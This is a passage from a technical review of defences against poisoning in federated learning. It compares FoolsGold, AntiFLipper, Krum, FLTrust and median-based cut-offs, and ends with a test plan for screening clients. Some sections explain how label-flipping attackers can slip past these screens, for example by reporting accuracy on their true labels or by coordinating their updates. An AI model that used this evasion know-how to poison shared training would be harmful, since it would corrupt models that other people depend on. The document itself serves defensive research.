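FoolsGold can penalise honest clients if they hold similar data. Suppose ten honest clients have evenly mixed data. For nine of them, the highest similarity to any other client is 0.95. For the tenth, which is slightly unusual, it is 0.80. After pardoning, the tenth client's weight is 0.33 and the others' weights are 0.05. Dividing by the largest weight gives 1 and 0.15, and the last step turns the 0.15 into 0, so the average consists only of the tenth client's update.

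In *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2021) observed such a failure on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and α = 0.9. Without attackers, accuracy was 9.7% under FoolsGold and 89.0% under the plain mean. They suggest that FoolsGold mistook similar honest clients for attackers.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer found a much smaller loss on the same photographs, with 20 clients and α = 1. Without attackers, overall accuracy was 75.9% under the mean and 73.9% under FoolsGold. The two studies' setups were too similar to explain such different losses, so the implementations probably differed. Even with the smaller overall loss, accuracy on dogs fell from 66.7% to 52.9%.

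The next table shows the percentage of the attacked class that the model still classified correctly in Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's experiments, when four of the 20 clients relabelled dogs as cats, or positive film reviews as negative.

| Data | Mean, no attack | Mean | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | FL-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly divided | 63.6 | 44.0 | 38.9 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
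| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 66.7 | 44.2 | 21.5 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Film reviews, evenly divided | 85.9 | 46.0 | 30.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 |

Both methods that examine the output layer did better than Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates and did worse than no defence. FoolsGold did well on the reviews because the reviews varied enough that honest clients' updates didn't look alike. It also helped that there were only two classes, so every row of the output layer was relevant.

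On handwritten digits, which vary less, the evidence conflicts. Fung and colleagues used FoolsGold to keep the attack success rate below 1%, even when honest clients had the same mix of digits. Jebreel and colleagues found that the attack almost always succeeded against FoolsGold when the digits were evenly divided among clients. The amount of local training may explain the difference. Fung and colleagues' clients sent an update after every batch of 50 images, so the updates differed by chance. Jebreel and colleagues' clients trained for three passes through their data, so their honest updates were probably more alike.

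### Accuracy as evidence

Label flipping can also be detected from accuracy, because the predictions of a model that has learned the true classes don't match false labels. *BRFID* (2026) gives an example with three clients that classify network traffic, one of which flipped labels. With 60% of labels flipped, the accuracy of the attacker's model had fallen from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined model's had changed by at most 0.02 percentage points.

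AntiFLipper instead measures the shared model's accuracy on each client's data. In the 2025 version, each client reported one accuracy figure, and the server lowered its trust in clients below the average in proportion to the square of the gap. This can lower trust in an honest client whose classes are hard to recognise. The December 2026 version corrects for the mix of classes and adds a check on the update.

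1. Each client runs the current model on its training data before it starts training. For each class, it counts the examples with that label and the number that the model gets right. It then trains as usual and sends these counts with its update.
2. The server pools the counts, giving more weight to clients it trusts, to estimate the model's accuracy Âₖ on each class k.
3. It calculates the accuracy it would expect from client j, given the share πⱼₖ of the client's examples in each class. The residual is the client's actual accuracy aⱼ minus this expected accuracy:

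rⱼ = aⱼ − Σₖ πⱼₖ Âₖ.

4. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the clients' last-layer changes and calculates each client's cosine similarity with it. A client fails this check if its cosine is unusually low, with a cut-off of about three standard deviations.
5. It keeps a trust score for each client from round to round. Persistently suspicious clients collect flags, and the server excludes them permanently when they reach a limit. A cap ensures that at least 60% of all clients remain.
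6. It averages the remaining models, weighted by trust.

The cap prevents a run of false alarms from removing every client. But if attackers make up more than 40% of clients, the server can't exclude them all.

#### An example with two classes

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of the examples in an easy class and 50% in a hard one. Three clients have 100 examples each. The flipper has 50 of each class and swaps all the labels, so the model's predictions match 10% of the flipper's labels on easy examples and 50% on hard ones.

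| Client | Actual accuracy | Expected accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90 easy and 10 hard | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Honest, 10 easy and 90 hard | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| Flipper, 50 of each | 30% | 70% | −40 points |

The honest client with mostly hard examples is 32 points less accurate than the other honest client, but its residual is zero. A server that compared raw accuracies could easily mistake it for an attacker.

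The table assumes that the server knows the true accuracy for each class. In practice, the server has to estimate these accuracies from reports that include the flipper's. With equal trust, the pooled estimates in this example are 77% for the easy class and 37% for the hard one. Both honest clients then have a residual of +13 points. The flipper's residual shrinks by a third, from −40 to −27, because it supplied a third of the examples with each label. If it had supplied 90% of them, its residual would be only −4 points.

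#### Tests with honest reports

The main test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 40% attackers and α = 1. The attackers truthfully reported the model's accuracy on their false labels. AntiFLipper reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the plain mean. It excluded all the attackers and none of the honest clients. These results and those below are averages over three runs.

When a random half of the clients took part in each round, accuracy was 71.0% with AntiFLipper, 63.6% with LFighter and 46.1% with the mean. AntiFLipper still found every attacker, but took 34 rounds on average instead of 15, because a client could be flagged only in the rounds it joined.

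AntiFLipper is less useful when the attack is weak. When 10% of clients were attackers, accuracy was 74.1% with AntiFLipper and 74.3% without a defence. The next table shows the results when 40% of clients were attackers but flipped only some of their labels.

| Labels flipped by each attacker | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, LFighter | Accuracy, AntiFLipper | Attackers found by LFighter | Attackers found by AntiFLipper |
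|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.9% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 46% | 100% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 17% | 100% |

AntiFLipper found every attacker, but the plain mean was slightly more accurate. An attacker that flips a quarter of its labels contributes three correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one, and the server loses the correct ones too when it excludes the client. Exclusion reduced the attack success rate from 5.0% to 3.2% with half the labels flipped, and from 3.7% to 3.2% with a quarter flipped. That reduction justifies the loss of accuracy only if the mistake the attacker is trying to cause is harmful enough.

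#### What each check contributes

Correcting raw accuracy matters most under heavy skew. At α = 0.1 with no attackers, a version that used raw accuracy excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%, compared with 57.6% for the plain mean. The cap alone reduced the exclusions to 8.0 clients but hardly improved accuracy.

The table compares versions of the method. "False reports" means that attackers trained on flipped labels but reported their accuracy on the true ones.

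| Version | α = 1, false reports: attackers found | α = 0.1, honest reports: attackers found | α = 0.1, no attackers: honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| Residual and cap | 62% | 96% | 2% |
| Cosine check and cap | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Full method | 100% | 96% | 0% |

The residual works under strong skew if clients report honestly, and the cosine check works against false reports if skew is moderate. With honest reports at α = 0.1, the full method found 23 of 24 attackers over the three runs and excluded no honest clients. Its accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 43.8% for the mean, but results varied by about ten points between runs. Without attackers, it reached 54.3%, compared with 57.6% for the mean.

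The overhead is small. For ResNet18, the counts added 84 bytes to a 45-megabyte upload, and measuring accuracy added 6.8% to a client's training time. The server needed 173 milliseconds per round, about the same as for the plain mean, while Multi-Krum took 4.1 seconds.

The counts reveal how many examples of each class a client holds, which a hospital may not want to disclose. AntiFLipper suggests summing the counts by secure aggregation and letting each client calculate its own residual, but does not implement this version. The server would still need to see each client's last layer for the cosine check.

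#### Attackers that report on their true labels

An attacker can train on false labels and use its original ones for the accuracy report. In the two-class example, the flipper would then report that the model recognised 45 of its 50 easy examples and 25 of its 50 hard ones, which would give it a residual of zero.

*AntiFLipper* includes a proof that no analysis of reports can expose such a client if the current model contains no trace of the flipped labels. The client calculates its false report the same way an honest client calculates a real one, from the current model, its inputs and their true labels. Under this assumption, the false report has the same probability distribution as a report from an honest client with similar data, so a detector that uses only reports can do no better than chance.

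The assumption holds in the first round, before the model has trained on any flipped labels. It weakens afterwards because the attacker's updates have trained the model to give false labels to some of the attacker's own examples, so it may classify those examples correctly less often than similar ones held by honest clients. At α = 1, a randomly chosen attacker with false reports had a lower residual than a randomly chosen honest client 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The residual alone identified 62% of the attackers, and the cosine check caught the others.

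At α = 0.1, AntiFLipper found only one of 24 attackers that falsified their reports, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than the plain mean's 43.8%. The cosine check also failed, because honest clients' last layers already pointed in very different directions.

The residual failed because attackers held most of the examples of some classes. Suppose attackers hold all the examples of one class, and their false labels have lowered the model's accuracy on it to 30%. They report 30%, the server treats the class as hard, and their residual is zero. In the experiment, raw accuracy from the false reports still ranked a random attacker below a random honest client 64% to 73% of the time. Correcting for label mix lowered this to between 46% and 58%, so the correction that protects honest clients with hard classes also hid the attackers.

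One possible remedy is to leave a client's own report out of the estimate the server uses to judge it. This would not help if no other client's report covers a class that the client holds, or if other attackers hold the rest of that class. The tests also didn't include attackers that coordinate or adjust their last layer to match the median, which could defeat the cosine check even under moderate skew.

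## Setting the threshold and testing the screen before use

A screen scores each client, but the server must decide how bad a score has to be before it excludes the client. A fixed cut-off can go out of date during training, as the discussion of GShield showed. A cut-off set relative to the middle of the current round's scores adjusts as the scores change.

### A cut-off relative to the other clients

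The usual method relies on medians. In the steps below, a low score is suspicious.

1. The server takes the median m of the clients' scores.
2. It calculates each score's distance from m and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. It multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 to get a scale s. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, and 1.4826 is 1/0.6745, so s estimates the standard deviation.
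4. It converts each score x to z = (x − m)/s and flags clients whose z is below a negative cut-off.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) sets this cut-off at −3.5. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 4,300 would fall below it.

Suppose the score is a client's median cosine with the other nine clients, and the ten scores are −0.12, −0.11, −0.09, 0.03, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The three negative scores belong to sign flippers, and the 0.03 belongs to an honest client with a rare class. The median is 0.085, the MAD is 0.03 and s is 0.044. The flippers have z between −4.6 and −3.9, so the server flags all three. The client with the rare class has a z of −1.2, so the server doesn't flag it.

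A cut-off based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed the attack. The scores have a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.093, so the worst flipper is only 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. With only ten scores, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of −3.5 would never flag anyone.

The medians also have weaknesses, which the table shows in two cases. In the first, the client that scored 0.09 is also a flipper and scores −0.10. In the second, the three flippers are honest and score 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11.

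| Round | Median | Scale s | z of the flippers | z of the rare client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flippers | 0.085 | 0.044 | −4.6 to −3.9 | −1.2 |
| Four flippers | 0.055 | 0.089 | −2.0 to −1.6 | −0.3 |
| No attackers | 0.100 | 0.015 | none present | −4.7 |

When four clients flip, the median absolute deviation of the scores doubles and the server flags nobody. The server also makes a mistake when there are no attackers, because the scores then lie so close together that it excludes the honest client with the rare class.

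Adding a second condition, on the score itself, corrects both errors. In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had a large language model write the server's aggregation rules. One of those rules flags a client if its median cosine is negative and at least 0.05 below the median for all clients. It would catch every flipper in the table and never flag the rare client. But when each honest client holds a different class, honest clients can also have negative cosines, so this condition suits moderate skew better than extreme skew.

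The server can also set a minimum for s. With a minimum of 0.03, the rare client's z would be −2.3 when nobody attacks, and the result with three flippers would not change.

### Choosing the cut-off from clean runs

Scores rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, so measuring how honest clients score is safer than assuming one. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, collected scores from development runs without attackers and set the cut-off so that 2% of those scores exceeded it. The cut-off was 2.03 scale units, close to the 2.05 that a normal distribution would give. In separate test runs with 20 clients, four of them attackers, the server wrongly rejected 1.65% of honest clients and caught 95.2% of attackers.

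The attackers planted backdoors, so the 95.2% can't be used to predict results for flipped signs or labels. The calibration procedure is still useful, because the false-positive rate in new runs stayed close to its target. However, the cut-off may not work for another model. When Kim and colleagues kept all their settings but changed the network and the photographs, the average attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 26.1%.

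The exact threshold matters more when data is skewed across clients. *MURIM* (2025), a paper on a reputation scheme for federated clients, reports a test of several cut-offs with 100 clients, a tenth of them unreliable. With evenly mixed data, every cut-off removed all the unreliable clients and no honest ones. With skewed data, lenient cut-offs let some unreliable clients stay, while very strict ones removed honest clients and lowered accuracy.

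### Several rounds of evidence and a cap

A 2% false-positive rate per round adds up if a flag has consequences beyond that round. If flags fell at random, a server that permanently excluded each client at its first flag would lose 87% of its honest clients within 100 rounds. If it instead required three flags within five rounds, it would lose fewer than 1% over the same period. An attacker that the screen catches 90% of the time would still have a 99% chance of being excluded within its first five rounds.

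Using evidence from more rounds removes errors due to chance, but not errors due to skewed data. An honest client with unusual data may look suspicious repeatedly. If the screen flags it in 40% of rounds, it has a 32% chance of collecting at least three flags in any given five rounds, so the server will almost certainly exclude it eventually.

The server can leave a flagged update out of the current average and use accumulated flags only to decide whether to exclude the client from other rounds. The rule from Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues excludes a client from any round in which it is flagged, and from other rounds once it has been flagged at least three times and in at least half of all rounds. Such a rule can protect an attacker with a long clean record, because a client that behaves well for 50 rounds and then attacks needs 50 flags to reach one half. Counting flags only over a window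 of recent rounds avoids this.

FedDMC, a detector that Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, describe and test, keeps a running average instead:

new suspicion = a × old suspicion + (1 − a) × current verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for malicious and 0 for honest, and suspicion starts at 0.5. With a = 0.8 and an exclusion limit of 0.8, a client needs five flags in a row.

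Finally, the server needs a cap on exclusions, in case the screen goes wrong. Without one, a version of AntiFLipper that relied on raw accuracy excluded about 18 of 20 honest clients. With ten clients and a cap of four, the server would exclude at most the four with the lowest scores and alert the operator if it flagged more. The language model's rule has a weaker safeguard. If fewer than three clients would remain, it excludes only clients with very long updates, and if that still leaves fewer than three, it excludes nobody.

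### Assuming too few or too many attackers

The cap contains a guess about the number of attackers, as do the settings of Krum and the trimmed mean. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of attackers and f̂ the number that the rule can tolerate. If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. If f̂ is equal to f or higher, the best possible guarantee on the squared error, relative to the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean, is proportional to

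f̂/(n − f − f̂).

This grows with f̂ even when nobody attacks. Suppose ten honest clients report numbers, seven of them 0 and three of them 10. The mean is 3. A rule that guarantees protection against three attackers has to return 0, because the three clients that reported 10 might be attackers and the other seven agree exactly. Its squared error is 9. The clients' average squared distance from the mean is 21, so the ratio is 9/21 = 3/7, which matches the formula for n = 10, f = 0 and f̂ = 3.

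Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean set to k = f̂. Attackers sent random numbers with a large spread. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
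| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there were four attackers, guessing three ruined the model. Guessing seven lowered its score by at most 2.4 points when the clients held similar data, but by 11 to 22 points when their data was strongly skewed.

The collapse below f̂ = 4 comes from attackers who can send very large values. Sign flippers with s = 1 would do much less harm. If the 12 honest clients all send g and the four flippers send −g, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 3 keeps nine honest values and one flipped value, so the result is 0.8g and training slows by a fifth. An operator who limits update length can therefore risk a lower guess than one who doesn't, and under strong skew the lower guess may well be better.

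Setting a screen's cap too high also does less harm than setting f̂ too high in a trimmed mean. The screen still removes only the clients it flags, while the trimmed mean drops 2f̂ values per parameter in every round, whether or not anything looks wrong.

If only some clients take part in each round, the guess at the number of attackers also has to allow for rounds that happen to sample an unusually large share of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that attackers can form a majority of a small sample, and derives a sample size that makes this unlikely. If a fifth of a large population are attackers and the server picks ten clients per round, attackers make up at least half of the sample in 3.3% of rounds. With 40 clients per round, this happens about once in 46,000 rounds.

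### Lower weight or exclusion

The server can give a suspicious client's update a small weight instead of excluding it. Shrestha and Joshi compared the two approaches on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 50 clients. Ten of them were attackers who raised every label by one, with 9 becoming 0. The server picked ten clients per round for 100 rounds. It scored a client by adding only that client's update to the current model and measuring the change in accuracy on 1,000 labelled images held by the server.

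The simplest rule weights each client by its current score:

weight = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

with z limited to the range from −6 to 6. A client at the median gets 0.5, while one at z = −6 gets 0.0025, or a two-hundredth as much. A second rule also considers past scores, recent participation and the update's direction and length, and uses the resulting trust value as the weight.

The full method adds a screen to this trust weighting. It excludes a client if z is below −3.5 or if a separate quality score is below 0.55. For an update of ordinary length, a quality score below 0.55 means that the update's cosine with the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates is less than 0.1.

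The table gives final test accuracy in percent with attackers present, averaged over five random seeds. Each seed determines how the data is divided, which clients are attackers, and the other random choices.

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Weights from current scores | 98.4 | 96.5 |
| Weights from trust | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Trust weights and screen | 98.4 | 95.3 |

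The trimmed mean dropped one value at each end, although a round had two attackers on average, so the server had underestimated their number.

At α = 0.5, the screen rejected 95.8% of the attackers' updates and kept 90.3% of the honest ones. At α = 0.1, it rejected 88.6% and kept 76.9%. Honest clients outnumbered attackers by four to one, so about half of the updates it rejected at α = 0.1 were honest. At that setting, weighting alone was slightly more accurate than the full method, although it accepted every malicious update. The full method also trims a tenth of the remaining values at each end, but with ten clients per round, this removes nothing once the screen has excluded anyone, so the screen probably caused the loss of accuracy.

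The screen also rejected 10% of honest updates at α = 0.5 when there were no attackers. A normal distribution predicts that its first condition would reject only one in 4,300. The fixed cosine limit of 0.1 may be responsible, because an honest client's expected cosine with the median of the others was 0.08 in the earlier example with noise three times as long as the gradient. The scale s is also unreliable with only ten clients per round. Shrestha and Joshi didn't vary either limit or report whether the rejected clients had unusual data.

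Exclusion has advantages that don't show up in accuracy. For example, a federation that pays clients for accepted updates must accept or reject each one. Lower weights preserve more of what honest clients contribute, but they work only if update length is also limited. Otherwise, an attacker with a two-hundredth of the normal weight could regain its influence by sending an update 200 times as long. A reasonable compromise is to reduce a client's weight after one suspicious round and exclude it only after several.

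### The same rules under both attacks

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested common rules against sign flipping and label flipping under the same conditions. Three of ten clients attacked in all 60 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. They either reversed and tripled their updates (s = 3) or flipped all their labels by the inverse rule. The table gives accuracy in percent and the attackers' average share of the aggregate. The attack results are averages over two seeds.

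| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, signs flipped | Attackers' share | Accuracy, labels flipped | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3 | 10.0 | 29.1% | 78.9 | 29.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.9 | 57.2 | 9.7% | 71.2 | 26.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1 | 51.4 | 10.5% | 71.9 | 27.0% |
| Krum | 53.0 | 51.8 | 0.0% | 52.7 | 0.8% |
| FLTrust | 87.8 | 86.0 | 0.0% | 86.2 | 2.4% |
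| Rules written by the language model | 87.8 | 85.2 | 0.4% | 84.9 | 4.3% |

FedAvg was no better than guessing under sign flipping, at 10.0%, but beat the median under label flipping. It failed under sign flipping because attackers with 29.1% of the weight reverse the average once s exceeds 2.4, and here s was 3. The server did not limit the length of updates for FedAvg. A limit of 1.5 times the median length would have kept the average pointing in the right direction, so the 10.0% result doesn't show how the mean would perform with a length limit.

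The share of the median's values that came from attackers explains the second result. Tripled and reversed values usually lie at the edge of the range, so less than a tenth of the median's values came from attackers. Falsely labelled data produce values of ordinary size, many of them in the middle of the range. Under that attack, 26.7% of the median's values came from attackers, close to the 30% expected from picking clients at random. The median therefore gave almost no protection and still discarded useful differences between honest clients. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' argument for the mean under false labels, although FedAvg still lost eight points to the attack and FLTrust lost fewer than two.

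Krum reached about 52% or 53% accuracy in all three conditions, so its poor performance has little to do with the attacks. It kept only one client's update each round and therefore learned from one skewed mix of classes at a time. On the same two seeds without attackers, it was 34 points less accurate than FedAvg. Its recall was almost perfect, but it also excluded nearly all the honest clients.

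FLTrust did best under both attacks. Its root set had 500 images, 50 from each class, taken from the same collection as the clients' data. It would probably do worse with a smaller or less representative root set.

#### How the language model found the attackers

The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a new aggregation program every ten rounds. It could run code on the server to compare the updates and test a few candidate models on the 500 root images, but it had no access to the clients' data or the attackers' identities.

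In the first round of one sign-flipping run, the model found three updates about three times the median length. Their cosines were positive with one another and about −0.2 with the mean of the other seven. A ready-made summary, which compared each client with the mean of all the others, gave all seven honest clients a negative cosine because the three long updates dominated that mean. The model therefore switched to each client's median cosine, which doesn't depend on update length. The root images helped little so early in training, when accuracy was 12.6% without the three clients and 11.4% with them. In both runs, the resulting programs excluded all three attackers starting in the first round and excluded no honest clients.

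With s = 1, the flipped updates would have ordinary lengths, so that part of the evidence would disappear. The evidence from the cosines would remain, but the experiments didn't test s = 1.

Label flippers took longer to find. In one run, the program excluded the first attacker in round 5 because its update was unusually long. In round 11, the language model identified the other two. The three attackers' updates resembled one another, and their output layers changed by 34% to 46% of the layer's length, compared with 18% to 27% for the other clients. On the root images, the attackers' own models reached 6% to 13% accuracy, while an honest client with skewed data reached 38%. In the other run, the program excluded all three attackers in round 11 but readmitted them in round 20. It also excluded an honest client in two rounds.

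More serious mistakes occurred when there were no attackers. In one test, some clients trained smaller versions of the model, and two of them held no images of one class. Honest training without examples of a class makes a model less likely to predict it, as label flipping does, and the language model concluded that the two clients were flipping that class's labels. Its programs excluded them in 36 of 40 rounds. The smaller model reached about 53% accuracy while they were excluded and 58% to 63% in rounds when they took part.

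The calls to the language model cost $0.79 per training run on average. The method doesn't work with secure aggregation.

### Agreement and conflict with other tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in the FLPoison benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent against eight attacks on the update, including sign flipping, across both evenly divided and skewed data (α = 0.5).

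| Data | Mean | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.4 | 58.4 | 72.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.2 | 60.2 | 68.8 | 72.0 |

Among these four, FLTrust came first and the median second, as they did under the threefold sign flip. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attacker share from 10% to 48% on the digits, FLTrust lost about one point, while Krum lost about 35.

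They also found that simple sign flipping did more damage on the photographs than several subtler attacks. It lowered the average accuracy across the defences from 71.2% to 54.2%, while the A Little Is Enough attack lowered it only to 70.1%. A screen therefore still needs to be tested against sign flipping, even if it resists more sophisticated attacks.

FLPoison is less informative about label flipping because it averages each defence's results over label flipping and six other attacks, mostly backdoors. Krum kept the average attack success rate on the photographs at 9%, but with skewed data it was 10 to 14 points less accurate than the mean. This fits the accuracy Krum lost without attackers in the previous comparison.

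FLTrust reached only 27.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the plain mean, when Kim and colleagues tested it against backdoors on photographs in 100 classes with α = 0.1. The root set again had 500 images, but only five per class, and the clients' data were more skewed. Either difference could explain the poor result, and an operator should test both before relying on a root set.

The screen that Mármol Campos and colleagues propose in *FLAegis* shows the risk of false alarms. It replaces each model weight with one of 45 symbols according to its size, calculates cosines between the clients' symbol sequences, and lets a clustering method choose the number of groups. If the method finds more than one group, the server splits the clients in two and discards the smaller part. It then combines the rest by estimating the most common value of each parameter. They tested the screen on handwritten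 characters split among 50 clients by writer.

When 10% to 40% of clients flipped labels, the screen classified every client correctly. With no attackers, it classified only 76% to 82% of clients correctly, wrongly flagging about a fifth of them. Testing only with 10% or more attackers would have missed this problem. The tests didn't include plain sign flipping.

The false alarms did little damage to overall accuracy, which was 83.2% to 83.6% without attackers, compared with 84.5% for FedAvg. This supports the view in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) that catching attackers matters more than avoiding false alarms as long as most clients are honest. That view is reasonable if other honest clients have data similar to that of the clients wrongly flagged, but it fails when a flagged client holds the only examples of a class. With 62 kinds of characters,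 losing one class would barely lower overall accuracy.

How a test chooses its attackers can also favour one kind of screen. Mármol Campos and colleagues drew new attackers every round, so a client's past behaviour did not predict its present behaviour. FedDMC, which relies on past verdicts, classified only about 60% of clients correctly under label flipping. It might do better if the attackers stayed the same from round to round, which is more likely when someone has taken over a particular set of devices.

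### A test plan

An operator can run most tests in simulation with the real model, the real number of local steps, and either public data or data from a few trusted clients. In the base case below, α = 0.5, 20% of clients are attackers, and every client takes part in every round. Each row changes one part of the base case. If a row doesn't name an attack, the operator runs a sign flip with s = 1 and an inverse flip of all labels.

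| Test | Settings | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | α = 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 4 |
| Sign flips | s = 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 | 4 |
| Label flips | Inverse rule and one class to another, each with 100%, 50% and 25% of the labels | 6 |
| Skew | α = 10, 1 and 0.1 | 6 |
| Attacker share | 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% | 8 |
| Partial participation | The number of clients that the real server will pick per round | 2 |

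The operator should start with runs that have no attackers, using them to set the cut-off and to measure how much harm the screen does when there is no attack. The cut-off should be set on some seeds and error rates measured on others. Tests of sign flipping should include unamplified flips (s = 1) as well as larger values of s, since a screen may detect amplified flips by length alone. Tests should also include partial label flips, to check whether excluding the attackers is worthwhile. In AntiFLipper's tests, the plain mean was slightly more accurate than a perfect screen when attackers flipped a quarter or half of their labels.

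Each setting needs a comparison of at least three methods: the mean with a length limit, the proposed screen, and a mean that leaves out the known attackers. The third shows how much accuracy a perfect screen could recover. Kim and colleagues included this third method, and their screen came within 0.3 points of its accuracy.

All methods should use the same seeds, so that they face the same division of data, starting model, attackers and choice of clients in each round. The operator can then compare them seed by seed. Accuracy can vary widely between seeds. With 20% label flippers at α = 0.5, Shrestha and Joshi found that FedAvg's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 33 points across five seeds. Averaging accuracy over the last ten rounds reduces the effect of a single bad round.

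Five seeds are too few for the exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice, to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With n pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Testing three methods in 30 settings with six seeds each takes 540 runs. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues needed 16 minutes for 60 rounds of FedAvg with a ResNet-18 on one graphics card. At that speed, the 540 runs would take about six days, plus the time for the screen itself.

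For each run, the operator should record:

- accuracy for every class, and the attack success rate if attackers change one class to another
- recall, and the number of rounds before the server excludes each attacker for good
- the false-positive rate for each honest client separately
- the server's time and memory per round

An average false-positive rate can hide unfair treatment of one client. With 50 honest clients and 100 rounds, a 2% false-positive rate means 100 wrong exclusions. The server might have excluded each client twice, which is harmless, or the same client in every round.

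Server time depends strongly on the method. In FLPoison, with a small digit-recognition model, most rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long as the mean, and FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long. These ratios overstate the practical burden, because averaging a small model takes almost no time. The operator should measure seconds per round with the real model and number of clients, especially for methods that compare every pair of clients.

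The plan does not test attackers who know how the screen works. A few extra runs can cover the simplest ways to evade it: flippers that send identical updates, flippers that attack in only two rounds out of five, and label flippers that report false accuracy. Another run should cover attacks that begin only in the last ten rounds, since the model has no time to recover from them.

After the simulations, the server can run the screen on the live federation for a while, recording which clients it flags without excluding any. If it flags far more clients than expected from the clean runs, there may be attackers, or the real clients may differ more than the simulated ones. The operator can ask the flagged clients about their data and check whether the model gets worse on certain classes without their updates. If the model does get worse, the cut-off needs to change before the screen starts excluding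 clients.
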